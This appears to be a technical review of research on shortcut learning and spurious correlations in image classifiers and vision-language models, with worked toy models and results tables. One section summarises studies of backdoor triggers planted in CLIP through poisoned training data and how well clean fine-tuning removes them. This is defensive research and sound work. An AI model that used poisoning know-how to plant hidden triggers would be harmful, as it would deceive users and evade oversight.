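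A stronger cue also makes a shortcut easier to detect when a correction leaves a little of $b$ behind. With $a=2$ and $b=0.1$, changing the background flips only 2.4% of the answers, which a tester might mistake for noise. When the background cue is five times as strong, the same change flips 12.1%.

With limited data, a biased refit can rely on a spurious cue even when the core feature is nearly perfect. In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,000 training examples with a core feature that could classify almost every example correctly on its own and a cue that agreed with the label 90% of the time. They made the cue five times as large as the core feature and added many noise features. Logistic regression still relied on the cue, and when there were enough noise features, it used them to memorise the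 examples where the cue disagreed with the label. Image embeddings also have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, often with few training images from the rare groups.

Real embeddings behave much like the toy model. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze the encoder of a ResNet-50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. A linear classifier could predict both the bird and the background well from the embeddings. Worst-group accuracy was 60.2% when they fitted a final layer to the biased Waterbirds training set, and 82.9% (± 3.9 points) when they fitted final layers to images evenly split between land and water backgrounds. The encoder was the same in both cases and had never trained on Waterbirds, so any part of the 23-point difference that comes from the background's influence arose in the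 final layer.

### The argument from decodability

Two premises, both partly true, are not enough to show that retraining only hides a shortcut. The first is that a simple classifier can still read the cue off the model's embeddings after retraining. The second is that a later task or round of training can use any cue that is still decodable.

Methods that leave the encoder unchanged cannot erase a spurious cue from it. Last-layer retraining, described in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko 2022), is one such method. Yang and colleagues, and You and colleagues, trained only CLIP's projections, and PURGE kept the vision encoder frozen in its generative VLMs. A new projection can still drop the cue from the final embedding. Group DRO, Just Train Twice, RaVL and StarFT do change the encoder, so they could have erased the cue from it.

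In 2022, evidence emerged that Group DRO makes little use of this opportunity. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, compared it with standard training on image and text classifiers. They then refitted the final layer of every model on balanced data that it had not trained on. These are the results for a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds:

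| Training of the whole network | Worst-group accuracy | After refitting the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8% | 91.1% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.6% | 90.0% |

Group DRO's lead of almost 22 points over standard training disappeared after the final layer was refitted. The bird could be decoded about equally well from both encoders' features, so the lead had come from how the final layer weighted them. Once every model had a refitted final layer, no group-robust method beat standard training by more than one or two points on any of the four image datasets and two text datasets.

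Waterbirds alone would be weak evidence for this because its images are easy for the encoder. A ResNet-50 that had never trained on Waterbirds reached 88.2% after refitting, which leaves little room for any training method to show an improvement. The other datasets provide stronger evidence. On satellite images and chest X-rays, for instance, training on the target data clearly improved the features.

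The refitted accuracies directly measure only how well the encoder represents the bird, though. Izmailov and colleagues tested the background separately by training a classifier to predict it from the embeddings. For networks with standard training, this classifier's worst-group accuracy was about 91%, so the background was as easy to decode as the bird. Similarly, *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) found that a hair-colour classifier placed men and women without blond hair in separate regions of its embedding space, although its training labels didn't include gender.

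Izmailov and colleagues also came close to a relearning test. In most of their Group DRO runs, worst-group accuracy was poor by the end of training, and refitting the final layer largely restored it. The networks had apparently begun to give the cue more weight again while still encoding the core feature. But the runs only continued the same training and had no control, so they can't show whether the networks relearned the cue faster than a model that had never used it would have learned it.

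Retraining the whole network can reduce the information it encodes about a cue. In experiments with digits, *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) found that Just Train Twice achieved higher worst-group accuracy than standard training, and that its embeddings depended more on the class and less on the cue. Standard training sometimes has this effect too. In Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, gender became harder to decode from many models as they trained on CelebA, though the background in Waterbirds showed no consistent trend. The cue is therefore certain to stay decodable from a frozen encoder, but only likely to stay decodable from a retrained one.

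The result also depends on the layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) point out that networks can discard important attributes towards the last layer, and they improved worst-group accuracy by fitting a classifier to features from all layers. The same method could also recover a lost spurious cue. Even if a classifier can't detect the water from the final embedding, one fitted to features from a few layers earlier may, and further training could bring that information back into the final embedding.

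### Decodable is not the same as used

The other premise, that a model can use whatever is decodable, is true, but decodable cues range from those that dominate any new classifier to those that hardly affect it. Holstege and colleagues show this with whitening, which rescales an embedding so that every direction in it has the same variance. This is reversible except in directions where the data don't vary, so a linear classifier can decode the same things before and after. But the cue no longer gets extra influence from having a larger variance. Under the settings of their simulation, their formula for large samples gives the cue only about 2% as much influence as the core feature after whitening. Whitening needs no labels or knowledge of the cue, and in the simulation it greatly improved worst-group accuracy without erasing anything.

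*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) measures separately whether camera traces can be decoded from an encoder and whether they are used. These traces are faint patterns left in a picture by cameras and image software, such as those from JPEG compression, that people can't normally see. The paper argues that encoders learn to detect them because they correlate with what is in the picture. On the web, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

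To measure decodability, they trained a linear classifier to predict the compression settings or the camera from frozen embeddings. To measure use, they classified each test image by the labels of its nearest neighbours under two conditions. In one, only the images of the correct class shared the test image's processing. In the other, only the images of wrong classes did. The interference score is

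$$\Delta = \big|A_{\text{correct class shares processing}} - A_{\text{wrong classes share processing}}\big|,$$

where $A$ is accuracy. It is zero if processing has no effect on which images the encoder places close together.

Stojnić and colleagues then varied the strength of the cue. They assigned each ImageNet class one of 22 compression settings and applied it to between 0% and 100% of the class's images, with random settings for the rest. With no correlation, the settings could be decoded from the embeddings of an image-only ResNet-50 only at about chance level. As the correlation grew, decodability and interference both rose. Other traces, such as resizing and camera make, also became more decodable, although the researchers had not linked them to any class. Strong correlations lowered accuracy on ordinary images but raised it on test images with the same pairing of class and compression,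 as expected of a shortcut.

The results were different for vision-language models. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks with CLIP's loss on three sets of 6.4 million captioned images, in which the correlation between topic and camera data was weak (0.166 on a scale from 0 to 1), natural (0.255) or strong (0.396). The strongest correlation consistently led to more interference, but decodability showed no clear pattern. How much camera information can be decoded from a contrastive VLM's embeddings is evidently a poor guide to how much the camera affects its similarity scores.

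One linear layer added after the frozen network can correct an existing encoder for these traces. Stojnić and colleagues trained this layer to make compression settings hard to predict while keeping the embeddings close to the originals. For CLIP, SigLIP and several image-only encoders, it reduced both decodability and interference, even for traces it was not trained on. Recognition stayed as good as before or improved slightly. But the encoder itself is unchanged, so using it without the added layer brings all the traces back. In every ResNet-50 they examined, the traces were strongly decodable after two of the five blocks, and only the later blocks of a normally trained network began to discard them.

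### Removing the association and keeping the concept

Hardly anyone needs a model to detect how strongly an image was compressed, so erasing that information is a reasonable aim, although the networks most sensitive to compression were also better at detecting AI-generated images. But a VLM still needs information about water to answer other questions, which is the main objection to the argument from decodability. In the toy model, the shortcut is the weight $b$ that the bird question puts on the cue $z$, not the cue itself. The bird question needs $b=0$, but a question about the background needs a large weight on $z$, and both use the same encoder.

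Being able to decode the water therefore doesn't show whether the model uses it to identify birds. A better check combines the pair test on the bird question with ordinary accuracy on questions about water. The correction should lower the pair-test score without reducing that accuracy.

Erasing a concept can also do damage on images that don't contain it. *SwordBench* tests this by finding a direction $v$ of length one that stands for a concept, and subtracting the part of each embedding $h$ that lies along it:

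$$\bar h = h - (v\cdot h)\,v .$$

The benchmark then uses embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 to measure how much a small classifier's accuracy changes on images without the concept. A linear support vector machine found directions that detected concepts very well and overlapped little with one another, but subtracting them still reduced accuracy somewhat on these images.

The best evidence that the association and the concept can be separated comes from CLIP's attention heads. A head is a small unit that gathers information from the patches of an image, and the final embedding is largely a sum of what the heads contribute. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared images of birds on unusual backgrounds that CLIP misclassified with those it got right. Heads that mattered more in the mistakes are likely to carry the shortcut. When the task was to identify the type of background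 instead of the type of bird, a different head contributed most. Switching off the heads for the background made CLIP much worse at identifying it, whereas switching off the heads from the bird mistakes did much less harm. With the latter switched off, CLIP could also still match prompts that name both bird and background, such as "A photo of a landbird on ocean", almost as well as before.

So at least some of the link between birds and backgrounds is separate from CLIP's ability to detect the background. But for gender and occupations, Yeo and colleagues found that the heads that linked the two were the same ones that detected gender, so switching them off would remove CLIP's ability to detect gender along with the association. They suggest that a background is easier to separate because it fills more of the image, while gender is part of the person.

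The correction replaces the output of the shortcut heads with an average over the dataset. It also uses a language model's descriptions of waterbirds and landbirds to strengthen the heads that respond to the bird. Neither change alters CLIP's weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| CLIP model | Unedited | Shortcut heads averaged out | Bird heads strengthened | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
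| ViT-B/16 | 49.7% | 62.5% | 67.3% | 73.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | 44.5% | 51.8% | 72.9% | 74.6% |
| ViT-H/14 | 50.3% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 71.3% |

The same edits on randomly chosen heads made all three models worse, so the choice of heads matters. But strengthening the bird heads helped more than averaging out the shortcut heads in every model, and it accounts for nearly the whole gain in ViT-L/14. The toy model shows how accuracy can rise without removing the shortcut. Raising $a$ from 2 to 4 while $b$ stays at 2.94 lifts accuracy on birds with the wrong background from 31.8% to 60.4%. A method can score much higher on the balanced test because the core feature now outweighs the cue, but the cue could outweigh it again if the bird is fainter or the lake more striking.

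Yeo and colleagues also reused the shortcut heads from Waterbirds on CounterAnimal. The gap between usual and unusual surroundings shrank by only 0.4 points for ViT-B/16, from 21.1 to 20.7, and by 1.1 points for ViT-H/14. Perhaps other heads link other animals with their surroundings. There may also have been less to correct, because much of the CounterAnimal gap seems to come from size, pose and similar species.

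Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits than whole heads do. Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju (2026), in *Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use one to find the components of CLIP's embeddings that match a description such as "water background". They flag images whose embeddings fit poorly with the class that CLIP predicts, and edit only those. If the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular directions of length one that span the chosen components, the edited embedding is

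$$e' = e - \lambda\,QQ^{\top}e,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 setting how much to remove. For a ViT-L/14, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 31.9% to 68.7%, while average accuracy fell by about one point. For a ViT-B/32 it rose only from 41.4% to 52.8%, and a version that looks for the spurious components by itself barely helped that model at all (42.3%). Yalavarthi and colleagues think that land and water backgrounds are too varied for a short description to capture.

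Removing the whole space spanned by the components worked better than setting their activations to zero, probably because the autoencoder spreads a concept over more components than the search finds. An edit that misses some of them leaves part of the cue in place, so the shortcut may be hidden rather than removed. Yalavarthi and colleagues note that the projection can also damage useful features that lie close to the spurious ones. In a separate test, they edited embeddings for image search, where the imbalance between men and women in the top 1,000 results fell from 0.30 to 0.11 (zero would be perfectly even). This shows that the approach works on another task with its own edit, but not that an edit made for one task would work on another.

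*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extends such work to every layer. The researchers labelled by hand about 6,600 autoencoder features in CLIP and two image-only transformers, and traced how features in one layer affect those in the next. Early layers mostly held simple properties such as colour, and later ones held objects and their parts. The researchers used the resulting map to correct spurious correlations in ImageNet classifiers with manual edits. A map like this could also help find where a background first becomes linked to an animal, which editing the final embedding can't do.

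All these edits act while the model is in use and leave its original weights unchanged. If a developer later fine-tunes the same encoder for another purpose, training starts from a model that still has the whole shortcut.

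## Whether a shortcut survives retraining on unbiased data

Later fine-tuning could remove a shortcut by accident if the shortcut didn't help the model make correct predictions on the new data. Two papers from 2022 and 2023 reached different conclusions about how often this happens. Researchers usually test it by teaching a model a known cue, retraining it on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label, and checking whether the cue still changes the model's answers. A model that never learned the cue goes through the same retraining as a control. Most of these experiments used image classifiers with no language component.

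### Shortcuts that outlast their training data

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, pasted a yellow square onto some of the dog pictures in ImageNet and trained ResNet-18 classifiers on the result. They left the labels alone, so the square became a cue for dogs. They then adapted the classifiers to other tasks whose training images had no yellow squares. To test for the shortcut, they added the square to test images that a classifier $f$ had got right, and measured how often it now got them wrong:

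$$P\big(f(T(x)) \neq y \,\big|\, f(x) = y\big),$$

where $T(x)$ is the image $x$ with the square. A square can also cause mistakes by covering part of the object, which is why the comparison with a control matters.

With only the last layer retrained, the square caused more mistakes than in the control on all the new tasks. Retraining the whole network weakened the effect but did not remove it. Full retraining removed more of the shortcut from other network designs than from ResNet-18. Pasting the square onto more dog pictures made the original classifier more sensitive to it, but did not clearly affect how much sensitivity remained after retraining.

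Shortcuts based on natural cues also survived retraining. In one experiment, Salman and colleagues trained a classifier on COCO pictures in which people appeared with the dogs but never with the cats. They then retrained it on 970 pictures of dogs and cats without people. A person in the picture still made the classifier more likely to answer "dog", whether they had retrained only the last layer or the whole model. In another experiment, 80% of the young faces in the original training data were women and 80% of the old faces were men. After retraining on 10,000 pictures of women, half of them young and half old, the classifier was still more likely to call a man old.

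In their last experiments, Salman and colleagues tested associations that ordinary ImageNet classifiers already make, instead of planting their own. These classifiers link a chain-like pattern with the class "chain-link fence" and a yellow circle with "tennis ball". CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, has neither class. When the researchers overlaid the pattern or the circle on CIFAR-10 test images, classifiers pretrained on ImageNet and then retrained on CIFAR-10 predicted some classes far too often, while classifiers trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

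### Why data without the cue can leave it in place

Salman and colleagues explain this with a linear classifier. Gradient descent changes its weights only by adding multiples of the training images, so the weight on a feature absent from all those images never changes.

The toy model of birds and backgrounds shows that a cue can also keep its effect when it is present in every image but always has the same value. Its score was $S = ac + bz$, with $c$ for the bird and $z$ for the background ($+1$ for water, $-1$ for land), and biased training gave $b = 2.94$. Real classifiers also have an offset, so let $S = ac + bz + d$, with $d$ starting at zero. Write $p_i$ for the probability of "waterbird" that the model gives image $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ then changes the two weights by

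$$\Delta b = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)\,z_i, \qquad \Delta d = -\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i).$$

If every retraining image shows a bird on land, $z_i$ is always $-1$ and the changes to $b$ and $d$ are equal and opposite, so $b + d$ stays at 2.94 however long the training goes on. The score on water is $ac + b + d$, so the model scores birds on water exactly as before.

| Retraining data, equal numbers of each bird | $b$ | $d$ | Landbirds on land, accuracy | Landbirds on water, accuracy |
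|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 0 | 99.3% | 31.8% |
| Every bird on land | 1.47 | 1.47 | 84.1% | 31.8% |
| Half of each kind on water | 0 | 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% |

After retraining only on images of birds on land, the model classifies both kinds of bird equally well on land and looks fully corrected, but the bias reappears on images with lakes. The classifier that Salman and colleagues retrained on images of women behaved similarly on images of men. If the cue is absent from the retraining data, like the yellow square, $z_i$ is zero and $b$ doesn't change. Weight decay, a common penalty that shrinks all weights a little at each step, would slowly shrink $b$, but it would also shrink useful weights that are not used during retraining.

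In a deep network, unlike this model, the cue passes through many of the same weights as other features. Retraining those weights for a new task can disrupt the response to the cue by accident, which may be why the yellow square lost some of its effect when retraining changed the whole network.

The argument also has to be different when only the last layer changes. Salman and colleagues replaced that layer with a new one that had never been trained on images with the square, so the shortcut must have survived in the encoder. Presumably the encoder had learned to produce dog-like features for images with the square, and the new layer then assigned those images to whichever of its classes best fitted the features.

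### Correcting bias with the fine-tuning data

Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, were more optimistic. One version of their ResNet-50 had learned in pretraining to tell men from women in CelebA, and three controls had learned to recognise hats, bangs or chubby faces. They fine-tuned every layer of each version on 1,024 images to recognise one of 11 other attributes, then compared its false positive rates for women and men.

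The gender-trained version was more biased than every control on four attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no worse on the other seven. Inherited bias was larger when the attribute was more strongly correlated with gender in the new data, and when the attribute was harder to see than gender. It also faded with more data, and the difference from the control disappeared at about 512 images for earrings and about 4,096 for eye bags. But on a version of COCO in which the objects were strongly linked with gender, the difference grew between 1,000 and 10,000 images, probably because the shortcut still worked on the new data.

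Wang and Russakovsky then changed the share of women among the fine-tuning images with eye bags, either by collecting different images or by reweighting the ones they had, and kept the share in the test set at 20%. The table gives their results for MoCo, an image-only pretrained model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random image with eye bags than to one without. The gap is how much more often the model wrongly found eye bags in men than in women, in percentage points.

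| Women's share of training images with eye bags | Different images: AUC | Different images: gap | Reweighted: AUC | Reweighted: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 | 0.892 | 45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 | 0.886 | 34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 | 0.86 | 17 |

A modest change in the data removed most of the gap with little loss of accuracy. The result was similar for chairs in COCO, where raising women's share from 20% to 40% reduced the gap from 2.4 points to 0.2 without lowering the AUC.

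However, it's not clear that much of the 46-point gap came from pretraining. MoCo wasn't trained to link eye bags with men, but a model can learn that link when it is fine-tuned on data in which 80% of the people with eye bags are men. The table may therefore be evidence mainly about how to avoid teaching a new shortcut, and less about how to remove an old one.

### What explains the disagreement

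Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. This can't be the whole explanation, since Salman and colleagues also retrained whole networks and still found the cues in most cases.

| Cue from pretraining | Retraining data | Last layer retrained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square with dogs | No squares | Survives | Survives, but weaker |
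| Yellow square with dogs | Squares equally common in every class | Partly survives | Disappears |
| People with dogs | No people | Survives | Survives |
| Gender with age | Only women, half young and half old | Survives | Survives |
| Gender with age | Men and women, half young and half old | Survives | Survives |
| Chain pattern or yellow circle with an ImageNet class | Neither class | Survives | Survives |
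| Gender, with no link to the new label | Gender correlated with the new label | Not tested | Adds bias for 4 of 11 attributes, less with more data |

The content of the new data explains more. Training on data that lack the cue doesn't penalise the model for following it, whereas training on data in which the cue appears equally often under every label does. Wang and Russakovsky reduced the gap by fine-tuning on data that included both men and women, with and without the attribute. In that respect their experiments resemble the one with evenly distributed squares, where full retraining did correct the shortcut.

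Freezing the encoder matters most when the new data contradict the cue. A new last layer can ignore the cue only if the encoder represents the cue separately from the features the task needs. This seems largely true of birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds, where last-layer retraining works well. If an encoder has learned to turn a yellow square into dog-like features, a new last layer may be unable to ignore the square.

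The gender and age experiment is the exception, because its classifier remained more sensitive to gender than the control even after full retraining on balanced data. The type of shortcut probably explains this. Salman and colleagues used the same task, judging age, for pretraining and retraining, so the pretrained network already had features for "old" that were partly features for "man". Wang and Russakovsky pretrained their network on gender, so it could detect gender well but had no rule linking it to earrings or eye bags. In the toy model, this means starting with an enlarged cue but with $b = 0$. Retraining then only had to avoid introducing a bad rule, which is easier than removing one.

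The retraining in the age experiment was also short, at only about 200 updates (20 passes through 10,000 images in batches of 1,024). Longer training might have removed more of the link. The two papers also measured bias differently, so comparing them can't show how much each of these factors matters.

Retraining a VLM on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds with plain backgrounds would probably not remove the association between waterbirds and water, even though such data may seem unbiased. The data have to include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land, either collected or made by editing photographs.

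### Why fine-tuning can stay near the old solution

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, studied the same problem through the shape of the loss. They call a model invariant to a change in the input, such as a new background, if the change doesn't raise its loss. Two models are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same set of changes. A model that recognises a bird by its shape and one that recognises it by the water behind it are mechanistically dissimilar, even if they have the same accuracy on ordinary data.

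To see how two trained models are related, one can mix their weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in gradually changing proportions:

$$\theta(t) = (1-t)\,\theta_1 + t\,\theta_2, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if, along the straight path between their weights, the loss never rises above the straight line between its values at the two ends. Otherwise, there is a barrier between them. One conjecture is that two models with a barrier between them must be mechanistically dissimilar, even after accounting for the fact that neurons can be reordered without changing what a network computes. This has been proved for a simple network, and experiments on larger ones support it. Curved paths without a barrier can still join dissimilar models.

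Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce a model that is linearly connected to the pretrained one. This is probably because a pretrained model often does fairly well on clean images already, so a few small steps are enough to fit them, and none of those steps has to change how the model responds to the cue. Under the conjecture, similar models are linearly connected, but dissimilar models might be too, so the connection alone doesn't prove that the shortcut survives. The evidence that it survives comes from testing the models with the cue.

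Lubana and colleagues tested this with artificial cues. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the position of a small box indicated the class. They pretrained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the models generally stayed linearly connected with the originals and kept using the box. With a large learning rate, they were no longer linearly connected with the originals and stopped relying on the box, but when there were only a few clean images, they also lost much of what they had learned in pretraining.

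The strongest shortcut, learned when every pretraining image had a box, was surprisingly easy to remove. The model had learned nothing else about the images, so fine-tuning had to build new features from scratch, and it changed the model's mechanism even at a small learning rate. A model that has learned both the shortcut and some of the real task is harder to correct by fine-tuning, and nearly all pretrained VLMs have learned both.

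### Connectivity-based fine-tuning

Their remedy pushes the model across a barrier on purpose. Let $\theta_C$ be the weights of the model that relies on the cue, $D_C$ the data with the cue and $D_{NC}$ a small clean set. Connectivity-based fine-tuning minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(D_{NC};\theta) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_t\Big|\lambda_B - \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(D_C;(1-t)\theta + t\theta_C\big)\Big| \;+\; \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\|\mu_k(D_C) - \mu_k(D_{NC})\big\|^2 .$$

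The first term is the ordinary classification loss on clean images. The second term raises the loss of a mixture of the new and old weights towards a fixed value $\lambda_B = 1$, which creates a barrier between the two models. The third term uses $\mu_k$, the average embedding of class $k$, to bring images of a class with the cue closer to images of the same class without it.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 pretrained with boxes on 80% of its images. All the methods used 2,500 clean images. A model unaffected by the box would score the same in the first three columns and about 10% (chance) in the last.

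| Method | No box | Box matches the class | Box in a random place | Box matches, picture replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3% | 97.7% | 37.6% | 63.6% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 69.9% | 98.4% | 15.7% | 90.9% |
| Last layer only | 65.1% | 81.8% | 27.0% | 53.2% |
| Last layer, then whole network | 64.4% | 63.8% | 18.8% | 48.0% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 70.0% | 70.0% | 69.5% | 9.7% |
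| Training from scratch on the clean images | 47.5% | 47.4% | 47.5% | 9.7% |

Fine-tuning at a medium learning rate and the connectivity-based method have nearly the same accuracy on images without the box. The model that still followed the box would have looked slightly better if tested only on clean images.

The corrected representations are invariant to the cue on only some of the data, although the paper describes them as completely invariant. On CIFAR-100, where the position and colour of the box depended on the class, the same method scored 34.6% without a box, 69.3% with a matching box and 23.0% with a random one. The model still relied heavily on the box, though less than after ordinary fine-tuning.

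Both added terms helped, but on different datasets. On CIFAR-100, removing the barrier term brought accuracy with a matching box back to 99.9%. On Dominoes, a dataset that joins each CIFAR-10 picture to a picture of clothing, the model trained without the last term had an accuracy of 71.3% when the clothing cue was absent and 20.1% when it matched. The model had apparently learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, which also creates a barrier but is not an improvement.

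Connectivity-based fine-tuning has an advantage in this comparison because it retrains on the old biased images, which contain the cue, as well as the clean ones. The other methods used only images without boxes. Last-layer retraining normally uses balanced data that includes the cue, so its poor result here is little evidence about how well the method works as Kirichenko proposed it. Connectivity-based fine-tuning would also be hard to apply to VLMs whose developers have not released their training images, because it needs the old data. All the experiments used synthetic cues, and Lubana and colleagues left natural ones to future work.

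### Watermarked chest X-rays

In *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, Palepu and Beam (2022) trained a CLIP-style contrastive VLM on chest X-rays and radiology reports, and an ordinary classifier on the same X-rays with labels for five conditions. Both used a ResNet-50 image encoder. They planted a cue by watermarking 90% of the training images with symbols, using a different symbol for each condition. In 90% of the watermarked images, the symbols matched the patient's actual conditions. The other 10% showed the symbols for the conditions the patient did not have.

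They then trained both models further on roughly 2,200 clean X-rays, 1% of another collection's training set, at a tenth of the original learning rate. They gave the CLIP-style model a new classification layer for this step. The test set had 234 X-rays in three versions: without watermarks, with a condition's symbol on X-rays of patients who had it, and with the symbol only on X-rays of patients who did not. The table gives the average AUC over the five conditions. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, and one near zero means the model almost always ranks healthy patients above sick ones.

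| Model | No watermark | Symbol on patients with the condition | Symbol on patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-style, before clean training | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| CLIP-style, after clean training | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |
| CLIP-style, never saw watermarks, after the same training | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
| Classifier, before clean training | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| Classifier, after clean training | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
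| Classifier, never saw watermarks, after the same training | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |

After retraining on unbiased data, the CLIP-style model's performance gap between X-rays with helpful and misleading watermarks fell from 0.781 to 0.249. The gap was almost zero in the control, so about a third of the original effect remained. On X-rays without watermarks, the two fine-tuned CLIP-style models differed by only 0.008, far too little to reveal the shortcut. The ordinary classifier kept almost all of its reliance on the shortcut.

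Palepu and Beam credit the text reports, which give the image encoder a richer target than five yes-or-no labels. They may be right, since the CLIP-style model relied less on the symbols even before clean training. But its recovery afterwards could instead be due to the new classification layer it was given at the start of clean training. The ordinary classifier kept its old layer, which already linked each symbol to a condition. Giving both models a new layer would have separated the two explanations. The low learning rate and the absence of watermarks in the clean data also made this a hard test, for the same reasons as with the yellow square and the boxes.

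### Planted triggers in CLIP

Research on backdoors offers a little more evidence about contrastive VLMs. A backdoor is a shortcut that an attacker plants by adding a pattern (the trigger) to some training images and giving them false captions or labels. *CleanCLIP* (2023) reported that fine-tuning a poisoned CLIP's image encoder on clean, labelled images for a particular task could erase the backdoor. The average distance between the embeddings of an image with and without the trigger fell from 1.62 to 0.71, compared with 0.4 in an unpoisoned CLIP. So the trigger no longer controlled the answers, but it still moved the embeddings more than it would in an unpoisoned model. A test of how quickly the backdoor could return would have been informative.

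The CleanCLIP method trains the model on clean image-text pairs without task labels, partly using randomly altered copies of them. *Perturb and Recover* (2024) found that this failed on a striped trigger, which looked unlike any of the alterations. Adding stripes to the alterations fixed this but did not help with a text trigger. This supports the distinction between data that lack a cue and data that contradict it. Randomly striped images teach the model to ignore stripes, whereas clean images give it no evidence about them. But *Perturb and Recover* also reports that its own fine-tuning method completely removed the striped trigger using only synthetic clean pairs, so a suitable training objective may sometimes make up for the lack of contradicting examples.

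Backdoor triggers are deliberately unusual patterns, so these results may not carry over to ordinary visual cues such as a lake or a forest. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the bias-transfer experiments on a VLM by planting an ordinary cue, retraining on clean data and then testing whether the model still relies on the cue. The nearest recent work on generative models, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models*, starts with associations that the models already have and trains on examples chosen to oppose them, so it can't show what clean data alone would do. It also has no control model that never learned the associations.

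### Cutting small components out of a fine-tuning update

When fine-tuning itself created the shortcut and the earlier weights are still available, another option is to undo part of the update. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, a workshop paper from June 2026, tested this on language models without vision. For each weight matrix, they took the difference between the fine-tuned and the original weights and split it into components by singular value decomposition:

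$$\Delta W = W_{\text{fine-tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

Each component is a simple change to the matrix, and $\sigma_i$ is its size. They kept only the largest components and added the resulting update to the original weights, with no further training.

The experiments covered three models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and four text classification tasks. One task was to detect toxic comments, where mentions of certain groups of people had become a cue for toxicity. In all 12 combinations of model and task, keeping only some components of the update shrank the accuracy gap between examples that fitted the shortcut and examples that didn't. The gap shrank by 23% to 68%, while overall accuracy fell by less than two points. Keeping only 5% to 20% of the components worked best. The abstract gives the reduction as up to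 fivefold, but a 68% reduction is closer to threefold.

Keeping the smallest components or a random selection worked worse than keeping the largest. Fine-tuning with LoRA at a matching rank did not give the same benefit. Sun and Troitskii suggest that broad patterns of the task go into the largest components and weaker, less consistent cues into the smallest. They haven't examined the components directly, and they acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from moving the model back towards its original state.

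The method can't be selective when the shortcut alone is enough to fit the training data. In one of the paper's experiments, every negative film review in the training data carried a marker and no positive review did. Fine-tuning on these reviews lowered accuracy on balanced test reviews from about 88% to 51%. Cutting the update to 5% of its components brought accuracy back to 87%, but only by undoing nearly everything the model had learned in fine-tuning. A very easy visual cue, such as a background that the network learns before it learns the birds, might likewise end up in the largest components.

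The method needs no group labels to make the cut, but Sun and Troitskii used results on group-balanced validation data to choose how much to keep, and a user would need such data to do the same. The method is also less promising for generative VLMs that developers fine-tune with LoRA, since the LoRA updates in these experiments lacked the useful ordering. It can only move a model back towards its original weights, so it can't remove a shortcut that was there before fine-tuning.

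## What happens to the shortcuts nobody trained against

Most of the methods described so far correct one cue at a time, but a photograph usually contains several cues that predict its label. When retraining stops a model from using one of them, its loss goes up. Relying more on another cue is often an easier way to reduce the loss than learning more about the core feature.

### Two cues and a harder core feature

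The toy model of birds and backgrounds needs only one more cue to show the problem. Besides the bird $c$ and the background $z$, let each image contain an object $w$, which is $+1$ for a boat and $-1$ for a fence. Each cue agrees with the label in 95% of the training images, and among birds of one kind the two cues are independent. By Bayes' rule, the best score is then

$$S = 2c + 2.94\,z + 2.94\,w .$$

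Now suppose that retraining sets the weight on the background to zero and changes nothing else.

| | Both cues in use | Background removed |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the object | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Accuracy when both cues agree with the label | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy when only the object misleads | 84.1% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy when only the background misleads | 84.1% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy when both mislead | 2.6% | 31.8% |
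| Answers that flip with the object, on balanced backgrounds | 48.7% | 67.5% |

Retraining stops the model from using water as a shortcut, but the model gives the fence exactly as much weight as before. When a waterbird swims past a fence, the water no longer cancels the fence's effect on the prediction, so accuracy on such images drops from 84.1% to 31.8%.

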